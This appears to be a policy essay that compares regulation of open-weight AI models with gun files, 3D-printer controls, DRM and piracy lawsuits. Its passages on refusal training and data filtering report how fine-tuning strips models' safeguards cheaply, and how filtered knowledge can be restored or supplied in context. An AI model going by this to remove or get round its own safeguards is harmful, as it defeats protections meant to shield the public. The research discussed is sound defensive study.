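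A developer might also claim to be the speaker. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and train the company's models to follow it, which arguably makes the finished model an expression of those values. If courts accepted this, developers who deliberately shape a model's character would have a stronger claim than those who don't, and the same might be true of someone who removes a model's refusals to make a point about censorship.

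A more modest argument may fare better under the Third Circuit's test. CDT describes researchers who tested language models for racial bias by examining the probabilities the models assigned to words. They had to exclude GPT-4 because OpenAI's API revealed too few of these probabilities. A challenger could argue that such research is scientific exchange that depends on sharing weights, much as Bernstein showed that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas. The government would use the padlock comparison to argue that studying an object is different from communicating through it. It could also point out that exempting researchers would leave a general ban largely intact.

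### A printer that understands English

Both sides assume that people can tell instructions for a machine from communication with a person. Eugene Volokh, a free speech scholar, tested that assumption in Reason's *Free Speech and Computer Code*, written during the 2018 dispute over gun files. He imagined a physical device that, when plugged in, makes a 3D printer produce gun parts. The government could ban the device, even though engineers might learn from taking it apart, and it is hard to see why a file with the same effect should be treated differently. But a gun file also resembles a gunsmithing manual, and banning the manual would probably be unconstitutional.

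Volokh then imagined a printer that can follow plain English. Its owner tells it to carry out the instructions on certain pages of the manual, and it makes a gun. If the government may ban files because machines can act on them, it seems it could now ban the manual too.

Volokh's tentative answer was that whether a state may ban a file depends on what the ban leaves people free to say. A ban on today's specialised printer files still lets anyone explain in ordinary words how to make a gun, but once machines can follow ordinary words, a similar ban would leave no way to explain it. He worried that this distinction might be too fine to protect books reliably.

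He placed such a printer a few decades away, but language models can already turn a description in English into working software. The Third Circuit's factors give the manual some protection, because its author wrote it for people to read and most use it that way. Volokh's reasoning would also make a ban on publishing weights easier to defend than a ban on explaining how to build a model, since researchers could still publish papers and source code.

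### Which rules would probably survive

No US appeals court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech, so any ranking of possible rules is a forecast. The ranking below draws on the court decisions above and on CDT's ranking, which assumes that weights are speech.

| Rule | Risk under the First Amendment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Punish people who use a model for fraud, illegal discrimination or another offence | Low | The law targets the harmful act |
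| Set conditions for models that the government buys | Low | The government has more freedom as a customer |
| Make commercial developers disclose test results and similar facts | Moderate | Compelled disclosure raises free speech issues, but courts are more lenient about plain facts in commerce |
| Ban publication of weights with a defined dangerous ability, and punish violations afterwards | Unsettled | The rule resembles New Jersey's and depends on whether weights are speech |
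| Require a licence before anyone publishes weights | High if weights are speech | The licence would be a prior restraint |
| Control which opinions or topics a model may express | High | The rule targets content |
| Restrict research papers or readable source code | Highest | People write both to communicate with other people |

Lawyers disagree most about licensing. Rozenshtein's argument implies that requiring a licence for weights would seldom raise a First Amendment problem. CDT thinks courts would view such a requirement with deep suspicion. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive even if weights are speech, provided it has proper procedures. They are much less confident that classifying AI research as secret would survive, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

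CDT agrees with Mark and Scher that procedure matters, and it names the safeguards that would help a licensing scheme most: clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and quick access to a court. The State Department missed its deadline for ruling on Defense Distributed's files by well over a year. A delay that long would amount to a refusal for a model that competitors may overtake within months.

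New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge because it covers only code with one function, programming a printer to make a gun or part of one, and so excludes almost all other code. A general-purpose model has no comparable single function. Legislators have often considered using the amount of training computation instead, but CDT objects that this doesn't clearly correspond to any particular risk. A rule based on tests for a specific ability, such as help with making a pathogen, would be closer to New Jersey's, and easier to defend if a court applied *Junger*'s standard and asked for proof that the restriction reduces a real harm. Such proof has been scarce for gun files, and New Jersey has not yet had to produce any.

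A federal ban could also fail on grounds other than the First Amendment. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run a licensing scheme. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules already exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and that the main US sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials". A company that sued over the June 2026 order argued that Anthropic's model qualifies as such material. A judge who agreed could rule against the government without deciding whether a model is speech.

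## Regulating gun parts and printers instead of files

To turn a gun file into a weapon, a person needs a machine, materials and usually some factory-made parts. A government can regulate these instead of the file. This avoids the question of whether a file is speech, but in the United States it raises another constitutional question, because the Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms.

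Rules on parts can also cover guns made without a digital file. Many "ghost guns", home-made weapons without serial numbers that police struggle to trace, start as kits. A kit contains a partly finished frame or receiver, the core of the gun, for the buyer to complete.

### The federal rule on kits

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that the Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm makers, importers and dealers to hold federal licences, keep sales records, run background checks and mark their products with serial numbers. The act defines a firearm as a weapon that fires a projectile using an explosive or "may readily be converted" to do so, and the definition also covers the weapon's frame or receiver. Kit sellers argued that a part-finished frame fell outside this definition, so their customers could buy most of a pistol without a background check.

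In April 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the act, issued a rule to close this gap. The rule treats kits and partly finished frames as firearms if someone could "readily" complete them, and lists eight factors for judging this, including time, expertise, equipment and expense. According to ATF, licensed dealers must also put serial numbers on any home-made guns they take into stock. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide* (2026) reports ATF guidance that anyone may still make a detectable firearm for personal use, with a 3D printer or other tools, generally without a serial number.

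Gun owners, sellers and campaign groups challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the challengers argued that the Gun Control Act did not cover ghost guns at all, so the government had to show only that the act covers at least some of the products. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that it reaches "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers", as quoted in the ABA Journal. Howe's *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* notes that the Court left open whether the rule could apply to every such product. The Court also did not consider whether the rule violated the Constitution.

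### The Texas ruling of August 2026

The constitutional questions went back to Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, Texas. On 17 August 2026 he ruled for Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, six months after both lost their case over New Jersey's ban on gun files. The fullest account of the opinion is Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*.

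O'Connor gave two grounds. First, he found the rule too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. ATF could consider factors beyond the eight it had listed, and it had not specified how much weight each should have. He wrote that the result was "guesswork and intuition". The rule also exempted raw material until it became "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished gun part, but ATF had not specified when that happens.

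Second, he held that the rule violated the Second Amendment. Both sides apparently agreed that the amendment covers making and repairing guns, so the government had to show that its rule fitted the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. It pointed to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were meant mainly to prevent accidents, whereas ATF wanted to make home-made guns traceable.

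This second ground is the more serious threat to kit rules because ATF could answer the vagueness objection by setting a clearer threshold, but it could not supply the missing history by redrafting the rules.

Press reports disagreed about how far the ruling went. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* predicted a "dramatic impact on the 3D printer market". Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means*, more accurately said that the judge had not made all printed guns legal. His order stops federal officials from enforcing the two disputed definitions against Defense Distributed, the foundation and its members, and it covers only Defense Distributed's M1911 frames, build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. State laws remain in force. NRA-ILA, which welcomed the decision, also called it "narrow".

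The order extends to people who join the foundation later. CatOutdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026) notes that membership therefore now brings the protection of a federal injunction. Everyone else must still follow the rule.

The rule may not last in its present form. In spring 2026 the two sides told O'Connor in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that ATF was planning action on it. An appeal against his decision would go to the Fifth Circuit. That court gave challengers some help on 19 November, when it held in *United States v. Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment covers gun sales as well as gun ownership. But it sent the case back without deciding whether history justifies the federal licensing requirement, on which the kit rule depends.

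A rule on open-weight models could be vague in the same way. If a legislature wanted to cover any model whose refusals someone could "readily" remove by fine-tuning, it would have to define how much time, money and skill "readily" allows. A limit in dollars or hours of computing would be clearer, but would have to be revised regularly as fine-tuning became cheaper.

### Did police recover fewer ghost guns?

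Federal figures on guns recovered from crimes are the best available evidence on whether the kit rule worked. The Justice Department counted 92,702 suspected ghost guns between 2017 and 2023, with links to nearly 1,700 homicides. The Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches and Silencers* splits that total into 37,980 for 2017–2021 and 54,722 for 2022–2023. The table's figures for 2018–2021 and 2022 are calculated by subtraction, and the number of all crime guns that police asked ATF to trace comes from ATF.

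| Period | Suspected ghost guns | All crime guns traced | Ghost guns as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2018–2021 | 36,351 (about 9,100 a year) | 1,584,674 | 2.3% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

Ghost gun recoveries had risen seventeenfold in six years, but they almost stopped rising after ATF issued the rule. Police reported only 258 more in 2023, the first full year after the rule was issued, than in 2022. This fits the view that the rule made kits harder to buy.

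It also has other explanations. ATF reports that violent crime began to fall significantly in 2023, and police traced about one per cent fewer guns of all kinds that year, though ghost guns made up a slightly larger share of the total than before. The number of ghost guns that ATF traced rose by 1,000 per cent between 2016 and 2021, and the agency drew on that increase when it wrote the rule. Growth at that pace would probably have slowed anyway. Some of the earlier rise may also have come from police getting better at recognising and reporting these guns.

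A single year is too short a test in any case. Guns can circulate for years before police find them, so many of those recovered in 2023 may have come from kits sold before the rule. Its full effect would appear only in later figures. But murders fell by a further 17.5 per cent in 2024, so even a clear drop in ghost guns would be hard to attribute to the rule.

The national figures also can't isolate the effect of lawsuits that cities and states have brought against kit makers, because they combine places that sued with places that didn't. About a third of states have also passed their own laws on home-made guns. A better test would compare monthly recoveries in similar cities before and after a lawsuit or state law, and check whether other crime guns followed the same trend.

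ATF has also revised its counts. TechSpot cites an agency figure of about 45,240 ghost guns for 2016 to 2021, while the newer total for 2017 to 2021 is 37,980. The two totals are consistent only if police recovered more than 7,000 in 2016, over four times the number for 2017. Comparing an early total from the old series with a later total from the new one could show a fall that never happened.

The federal figures do not separate printed guns from kit guns either. According to ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, the first ghost guns that police identified were typically semi-automatic pistols made from kits. Printed guns have since become more common in crime, according to the Justice Department report described in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Police believe the person who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 probably used one. If the rule led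 some would-be kit buyers to print guns instead, the combined total would not show that shift.

Even a clear drop in ghost guns would not prove that violence had fallen. About 95 per cent of the crime guns that police traced in 2023 were not ghost guns, so a person who can't buy a kit has other ways to get a weapon. The rule could still do some good if violence did not fall, because investigators can start by tracing a gun's serial number.

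### New York's law on printers

In the Liberator dispute, the federal government restricted files but not machines. New York is now taking the opposite approach with a law, signed in May 2026, that could require 3D printers sold in the state to include software that blocks the printing of gun parts.

ABC News reports that a panel of experts must first write standards for the software, which would compare every design with a digital library of gun parts and reject close matches. The requirement cannot begin before 2029, and New York will delay it further if the panel decides that the technology isn't ready. California's Assembly has passed a bill that follows the same plan, but the state was still considering it in late August, when Schwaar wrote about the Texas ruling.

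The industry is divided on whether the idea can work. Physna, an Ohio company that sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press that the technology was "ready to be applied to this problem". Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supported both measures but "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. He estimates that the world already has more than three million 3D printers, and a rule on new sales would not change them.

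O'Connor's ruling does not directly affect New York's law, but Schwaar says it raises two questions. One is whether a state may use technology to stop people from making guns at home if the Second Amendment protects that activity. The other is how software can decide when a piece of plastic becomes a gun part if a judge has found ATF's own definition too vague.

### How a printer could recognise a gun part

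A designer's 3D file describes the surface of an object. Slicing software on the user's computer divides the shape into thin layers and writes a list of printer movements, known as G-code. A check could examine the original shape or the G-code before printing starts, or a camera could monitor the object during printing.

Shape-matching software measures features such as dimensions and curves and calculates how closely they resemble those of a known gun part. Someone has to set how close a match must be before the software blocks a design. Requiring a very close match lets altered designs through, while accepting a looser one also blocks harmless objects, since some gun parts look like ordinary brackets or tubes and toy pistols are made to look like real ones. The software also cannot tell whether the user is a licensed gun maker, and it may miss a new design if its library of known parts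 contains nothing similar.

False alarms matter a lot because most people print things other than gun parts. Suppose one print in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches every one but also wrongly blocks one per cent of other prints. It would then block about 100 harmless prints for every gun part.

### What two detection studies found

In *C3PO*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) tested both ways of inspecting a print. They took 22 digital models in ten categories, including pistols, toy guns, cups and horses, and used the G-code to draw each object from many angles. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then sorted the drawings by category. It was right 92 per cent of the time from a single view and nearly 94 per cent from three views combined.

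These results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a gun design that the network had not seen, because the researchers split the drawings at random between training and testing. The network had usually seen the same object from other angles during training. Overall accuracy also counts all errors equally, although mistaking a toy for a pistol would affect whether a printer ran the job and mistaking a revolver for a pistol would not. One of the models in the pistol category was a prop.

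For the camera method, the team used simulated views of objects growing layer by layer. The network was only 78 per cent accurate and needed an average of about 70 images to classify an object. A typical print produced about 100 images, so most of the object would exist before the printer stopped. When the network had to classify objects from fewer than 20 images, it was right less than 15 per cent of the time.

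In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six AI tools that turn a picture into a 3D design. They used pictures of gun parts, knuckledusters, devices for card fraud and other restricted objects. The safety checks on the commercial tools flagged fewer than 0.3 per cent of requests.

The researchers then tried several kinds of filter. Off-the-shelf image filters caught between none and 27 per cent of the hazardous pictures. Filters that examined the finished shape, the closest equivalent to a check inside a printer, did better but had trouble with harmless objects that resembled dangerous ones. Several safeguards combined let through less than one per cent of harmful designs but wrongly rejected 11 per cent of harmless requests. That rejection rate would probably be lower for everyday printing, because the test deliberately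 included confusing lookalikes. The tools that generate these designs also create a new problem for New York's library of parts, because they can produce shapes that nobody has catalogued. The team searched three popular design-sharing sites for 83 of its test objects and found exact matches for only 42 per cent.

### Why a processor is harder to police than a printer

The AI counterpart of the printer is the processor that runs the model. A printer receives a description of the whole object before it starts, and a gun part's shape reveals at least something about its purpose. A processor running a language model receives instructions for a long series of multiplications and additions. It does the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights whether the user wants a cake recipe or help with an attack. The two requests differ in what their words mean, but the processor handles those words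 only as numbers.

A chip could more easily check which model it is running. It could recognise an exact copy of a banned weights file by hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint computed from the file with a list of known ones. But quantisation and fine-tuning change the weights, and therefore the fingerprint, while leaving most of the model's ability intact. A looser comparison, like shape matching in printers, might confuse a banned model with a related permitted one. Errors would also do more harm than in printing, where wrongly rejecting a bracket blocks only one object. A chip that wrongly rejected a general-purpose model would block everything its owner uses it for, such as translation or medical note-taking.

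Gomes proposes chips that could attest to what they are running. These would help a cloud company or regulator confirm that a customer is using an approved model, but would not reveal what the customer is using it for. That would require a second program to read the requests and answers. A company that hosts a model can do this on its own machines, but on a private computer it would amount to compulsory monitoring. Even a program that interpreted every request and answer correctly would often be unable to determine the user's purpose, because someone who wants to repair a software flaw and someone who wants to exploit it both have to find it first.

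The kit rule avoids this problem because it requires the seller to check who the buyer is and keep a record, which doesn't depend on recognising what the buyer plans to do. Governments could ask the same of companies that sell specialised AI chips or rent out large amounts of computing power. Such checks would miss anyone who runs a smaller model on a computer they already own.

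## Copy protection: locks that travel with the file

A publisher that can't control its customers' machines can try to control the file. Film studios, record companies and game makers have long done this with digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit what a buyer can do with a file. AI developers do something similar when they train an open-weight model, before release, to refuse dangerous requests. In both cases, the user receives the lock together with what it protects.

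### Why the buyer ends up with the key

Encryption normally lets a recipient who has the key read a message, while an eavesdropper sees only scrambled text. DRM uses the same mathematics, but the recipient is also the person the sender wants to stop. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, a lecture to the company's researchers, Doctorow (2004) explained the problem using a DVD. The customer has to be able to watch the film, so the disc and the player must between them contain the scrambled film, the method of unscrambling it and the key. The designers can only hide the key and hope that nobody finds it.

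The DVD system gave each licensed maker of players its own keys, and any of these keys could open any disc. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that removed the lock. He and his collaborators had taken a key from a software player that hid it badly. The encryption was also weak enough for programmers to work out the other keys, so withdrawing the exposed one would have achieved little. In the *Corley* case, film studios won a US court order against a website that posted DeCSS, but copies remained available elsewhere. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

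The locks on HD-DVD, a later disc format, were meant to survive such a leak. If a key got out, the body that licensed the system could stop using it on new discs. In early 2007 hobbyists found a key, only 32 characters long, that opened the discs then on sale. The licensing body sent legal demands to websites that published it. When the news-sharing site Digg removed posts containing the key, users reposted it in such numbers that Digg gave up the same day. The licensing body changed the key, but hobbyists published the replacement before the first discs using it reached the shops. Even a successful change would have protected only future discs.

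### What the ban on unlocking tools stopped

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, bans bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making, selling or distributing tools designed mainly to defeat locks on access or copying. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing, but cannot make it legal to distribute the tools those uses require.

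The law worked best against companies. In 2004 a federal court stopped 321 Studios from selling software that made backup copies of DVDs, and the company closed within months. In 2009 a court also blocked RealDVD, a program that copied a film to the customer's hard drive and put a new lock on the copy. Free copying programs stayed online, often on foreign sites, and film studios could rarely tell what someone did with a disc at home. The ban kept DVD copying software out of shops but did not end copying. It probably deterred some casual users, who might have bought a simple program but would not have searched for a free one.

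It also discouraged research. In 2001 the recording industry warned a team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University that publishing its analysis of a music protection scheme could lead to legal action. The team withdrew its paper from one conference and presented it at another months later.

A similar ban on tools for removing a model's safeguards would be harder to define. People use the same fine-tuning software to adapt a model to legal drafting as to remove its refusals, so a ban on tools designed mainly for removing safeguards would miss most of the tools people use. It could cover companies that sell models with the refusals removed. It would also need an exemption for safety researchers, who have to attack safeguards to find out how strong they are.

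### What happened when record companies removed the locks

EMI, one of the four companies that controlled most of the music market, stopped using DRM on its downloads in April 2007. The other three did not fully follow until April 2009. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) used this gap to measure how DRM affected sales. It compared the change in EMI's online sales with the change at the other companies, across 5,864 albums by 634 artists. Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10 per cent. The EMI executive responsible for the decision recalled an increase of the same size.

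Most of the gain went to obscure music. Albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years sold about 30 per cent more online. Zhang found no clear effect on albums that had sold more than a million, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a third or a rise of nearly a quarter. Zhang attributes the gain to easier sharing between friends, which helped listeners discover musicians they did not know. Sales also rose for little-known albums that EMI's artists had earlier made for other companies, which supports this explanation. EMI's decision had not unlocked those albums, so a preference for unlocked files can't explain the increase.

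The other companies began selling some unlocked music through Amazon in late 2007, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. Zhang did not measure piracy, so illegal copying may have risen along with sales.

Even so, the locks seem to have protected little revenue. Pirated copies of the hits were already circulating, and people who paid for a song often could not play it on another company's device. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011) presents a mathematical model in which dropping DRM can reduce piracy, because the restrictions also burden law-abiding customers.

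### What a temporary lock can be worth

Defenders of DRM reply that it only has to slow down ordinary customers, like a speed bump. Doctorow rejected this argument because an ordinary customer doesn't need to break the lock, only to find a copy that someone else has unlocked. His objection is strong for music, where unlocked copies were easy to find, but weaker for a new video game, which may have no unlocked copies for a while.

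Denuvo, a commercial protection system for PC games, builds its checks into each game's own code, so crackers must redo much of the work for every release. William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo-protected games on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he estimated sales from player counts and user reviews. A crack in the first week after release cost a publisher about 20 per cent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5 per cent.

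heise's *Games* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked faster than others, which suggests that the comparison isn't skewed by crackers choosing the most attractive games first. After twelve weeks most games earned so little that a crack hardly mattered, and Volckmann suggested that publishers could then remove Denuvo, which many players dislike. The estimates use indirect sales figures, and because they measure revenue, they leave out what publishers pay for the protection.

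Denuvo is valuable even if it only delays piracy, because a game earns most of its money soon after release. A temporary lock on a dangerous ability in an AI model could likewise be worth having if it gave defenders time to prepare, but it would have to last for weeks, as Denuvo sometimes does.

### Refusal training as a lock

Refusal training does not last that long. It teaches a finished model to decline certain requests but removes little of what the model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into how models work internally, likens the result to a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further training can remove the wrapper without anyone having to find a hidden key.

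People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Some developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but in tests by outside researchers, the best of these withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). Separate filters that screen questions and answers offer even less protection, because a user who has the weights can run the model without them.

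Even a safeguard that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps may only delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars. That might stop a casual user who has never fine-tuned a model, but it gives defenders no useful time to prepare.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Some researchers therefore try to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might bear on biological weapons. The strictest filter discarded every document it caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training.

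The team tested the models with questions about harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, but the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

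Ten thousand steps is still not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing for an attacker who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the data to be the harder part. The documents they used in their attack came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

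Maiwald and colleagues also showed that the effects of filtering training data can be reversed cheaply when the missing data are easy to get. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. The larger models became clearly worse at tasks involving viruses, though most of the loss was on one family, the retroviruses. Their performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, restored almost all the lost performance, for about $80 of computing in the most expensive case.

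Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and note that developers often don't disclose how much they removed. Other teams have found that models trained without abusive text don't reliably resist attempts to make them abusive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for technical knowledge because such knowledge depends on precise facts from relatively few documents, while a model needs no precise facts to be abusive. Filtering is also difficult for computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

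### Removable modules and active suppression

Filtering also denies knowledge to people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers who need a model trained on virology. Training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, instead reports training a single model with removable parts.

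The model has a shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology papers, the virology module always changes, but the core changes only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes it. The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. The results closely matched those of filtering in models of up to five billion weights, and one training run replaced five.

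The modular method worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. On the subjects that were supposed to be missing, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model would after 85 per cent of its full training, compared with 60 per cent for the modular model. This matters because nobody can label a huge collection of text perfectly.

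A developer could publish the core and keep the sensitive modules on its own servers for approved users. Anthropic has mentioned the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

The evidence does not yet show that a published core would withstand a serious attack. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, compared with the 300 million O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attempt would partly succeed. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

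Another method uses some of the discarded documents to make the missing knowledge harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical texts out of the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. They then adjusted the model at regular intervals to make it worse at predicting such texts. The model, which had about one billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is an increase from roughly one book's worth of text to only about twenty. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

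### Why absent content differs from locked content

A locked DVD contains the whole film, so a person who breaks the lock needs nothing else. If the studio had left a scene off the disc, breaking the lock would not recover it. A filtered model is more like that disc, because an attacker has to get the missing knowledge from somewhere else.

However, the attacker may not have to train the missing knowledge into the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, as a model with a search tool might be. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. This weakness matters less if the passage already tells the attacker everything they need, and more if the attacker can find the right documents but needs help to understand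 or combine them.

A model may also infer some of what its developer left out of the training data, whereas a DVD player can't reconstruct a missing scene. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem because researchers can't yet predict when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless training data.

If one skilled group pays for the data and training needed to restore the missing knowledge and then posts the retrained model, everyone else can download it. Biddle and colleagues made the same point about unlocked films. Leaving knowledge out therefore raises the cost mainly for the first attacker. How well it protects against others depends on whether that attacker shares the model and how easily they can find it.

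## Suing services and users: from Napster to Cox v. Sony

Once someone has unlocked a file and shared it, the copyright owner can still sue the services that spread the copies and the people who download them. Record companies and film studios have tried both since 1999. Downloaders break copyright law most directly, but there are too many to sue them all, so the companies have put much of their effort into suing the services.

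In the United States, many of these suits have relied on contributory liability, meaning legal responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. The Copyright Act does not mention this form of liability. Judges developed it case by case, and their decisions gave programmers reasons to build file-sharing systems differently.

### From Napster to BitTorrent

Napster, a peer-to-peer service that opened in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Its servers kept an index of which users had which songs, but not the songs themselves, and every search went through that index. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that the record companies suing Napster would probably win, partly because Napster knew about the copying and could remove songs from the index. A court then ordered Napster to block the songs that the companies listed. Its filters missed some of them,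 and it went offline that July.

Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that passed searches between users' computers and did not need a central index, so the sharing could have continued even if both companies had closed. In court, the companies relied on a 1984 case in which film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), Sony won because people could also use the machine lawfully, for instance to record a programme and watch it later.

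Two lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005. It held that a company that takes active steps to encourage infringement is liable even if its product has lawful uses. Both companies had advertised to former Napster users, earned more when people used the software heavily, and did not try to filter out pirated files. After this ruling, a programmer who left out the index and avoided promoting piracy would be much harder to sue.

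BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, met both conditions. It splits a file into small pieces, and each person downloading the file also sends the pieces they already have to others, so a file spreads faster as more people want it. Early versions used a server called a tracker to connect these people, but later versions let users' computers find each other. Anyone can write software that follows the same rules. People also use BitTorrent to share lawful files, such as free operating systems. Rights holders can sue a website that lists pirated files, such as The Pirate Bay, but BitTorrent itself has no operator they could shut down to stop the sharing.

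Not every new design was a response to a court ruling. Cohen designed BitTorrent to move large files efficiently, and he released it four years before the Grokster decision. Many pirates went back to services with a central operator, even though these were easier to sue, probably because they were easier to use. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites a 2011 survey of Germans who used unlicensed sources for films and television, in which 80 per cent relied mainly on streaming sites and online storage services and only 2 per cent on BitTorrent.

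BitTorrent can carry model weights too, so determined users could fall back on it if legal pressure closed the main hosting sites.

### Lawsuits and warnings against users

In 2003 the US record industry's trade association began suing people who shared music. It sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 of them before ending the campaign five years later. Most settled for a few thousand dollars, though a jury later ordered one student, Joel Tenenbaum, to pay $675,000 for sharing 30 songs.

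One study of the campaign, cited in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014), found that the threats made pirated music scarcer but that plenty remained available. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the US Supreme Court also acknowledged that pursuing each individual infringer "does little to stem the tide" because infringement is so widespread.

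France tried warning users before punishing them. Under a 2009 law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it, rights holders report the internet addresses of people sharing their works on peer-to-peer networks. The agency then gets the subscriber's identity from the internet provider. A first offence brings a warning, a second within six months brings a registered letter, and another within a year can lead to prosecution. A subscriber who ignores the warnings and lets the piracy continue can be fined up to €1,500.

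Danaher and colleagues compared weekly iTunes music sales in France with those in five other European countries between July 2008 and May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, then averaged 22 to 25 per cent more than the researchers would have expected without the law. The increase began while parliament was still debating the law, about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning, and nobody received a penalty during the period studied. If the law caused the increase, it did so through publicity and fear of punishment.

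Sales of rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, rose by 30 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a group of less pirated genres including classical music and jazz. That pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but the estimate for rap is so imprecise that chance could account for it. France was also the only country in the comparison with such a law, so some other change there that spring may have contributed to the overall increase. The record companies supplied the data, and their international federation paid Danaher for presenting the results, although the team did the research independently.

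It is not clear how long the gain lasted. Danaher and colleagues saw signs that the gap between France and the other countries was narrowing by 2011, but could not tell whether this was more than chance. Aguiar and colleagues cite the Danaher study as evidence that the gain diminished after six months, which is a stronger claim than the study makes. Ruben Savelkoul of KU Leuven later compared France with Belgium and the Netherlands, according to TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Law Decreased Music Consumption Variety, Research Suggests* (2019). Savelkoul found that the effect on sales shrank over time, except for bigger artists, according to Techdirt's *Study*.

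Arcom, the regulator that now runs the scheme, is more positive. Its 2025 report for the French National Assembly, *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage*, puts the number of people using peer-to-peer networks for piracy at 1.3 million in 2025, down from 8.3 million in 2009. At each stage of the procedure, 75 per cent of the people Arcom warns do not reoffend.

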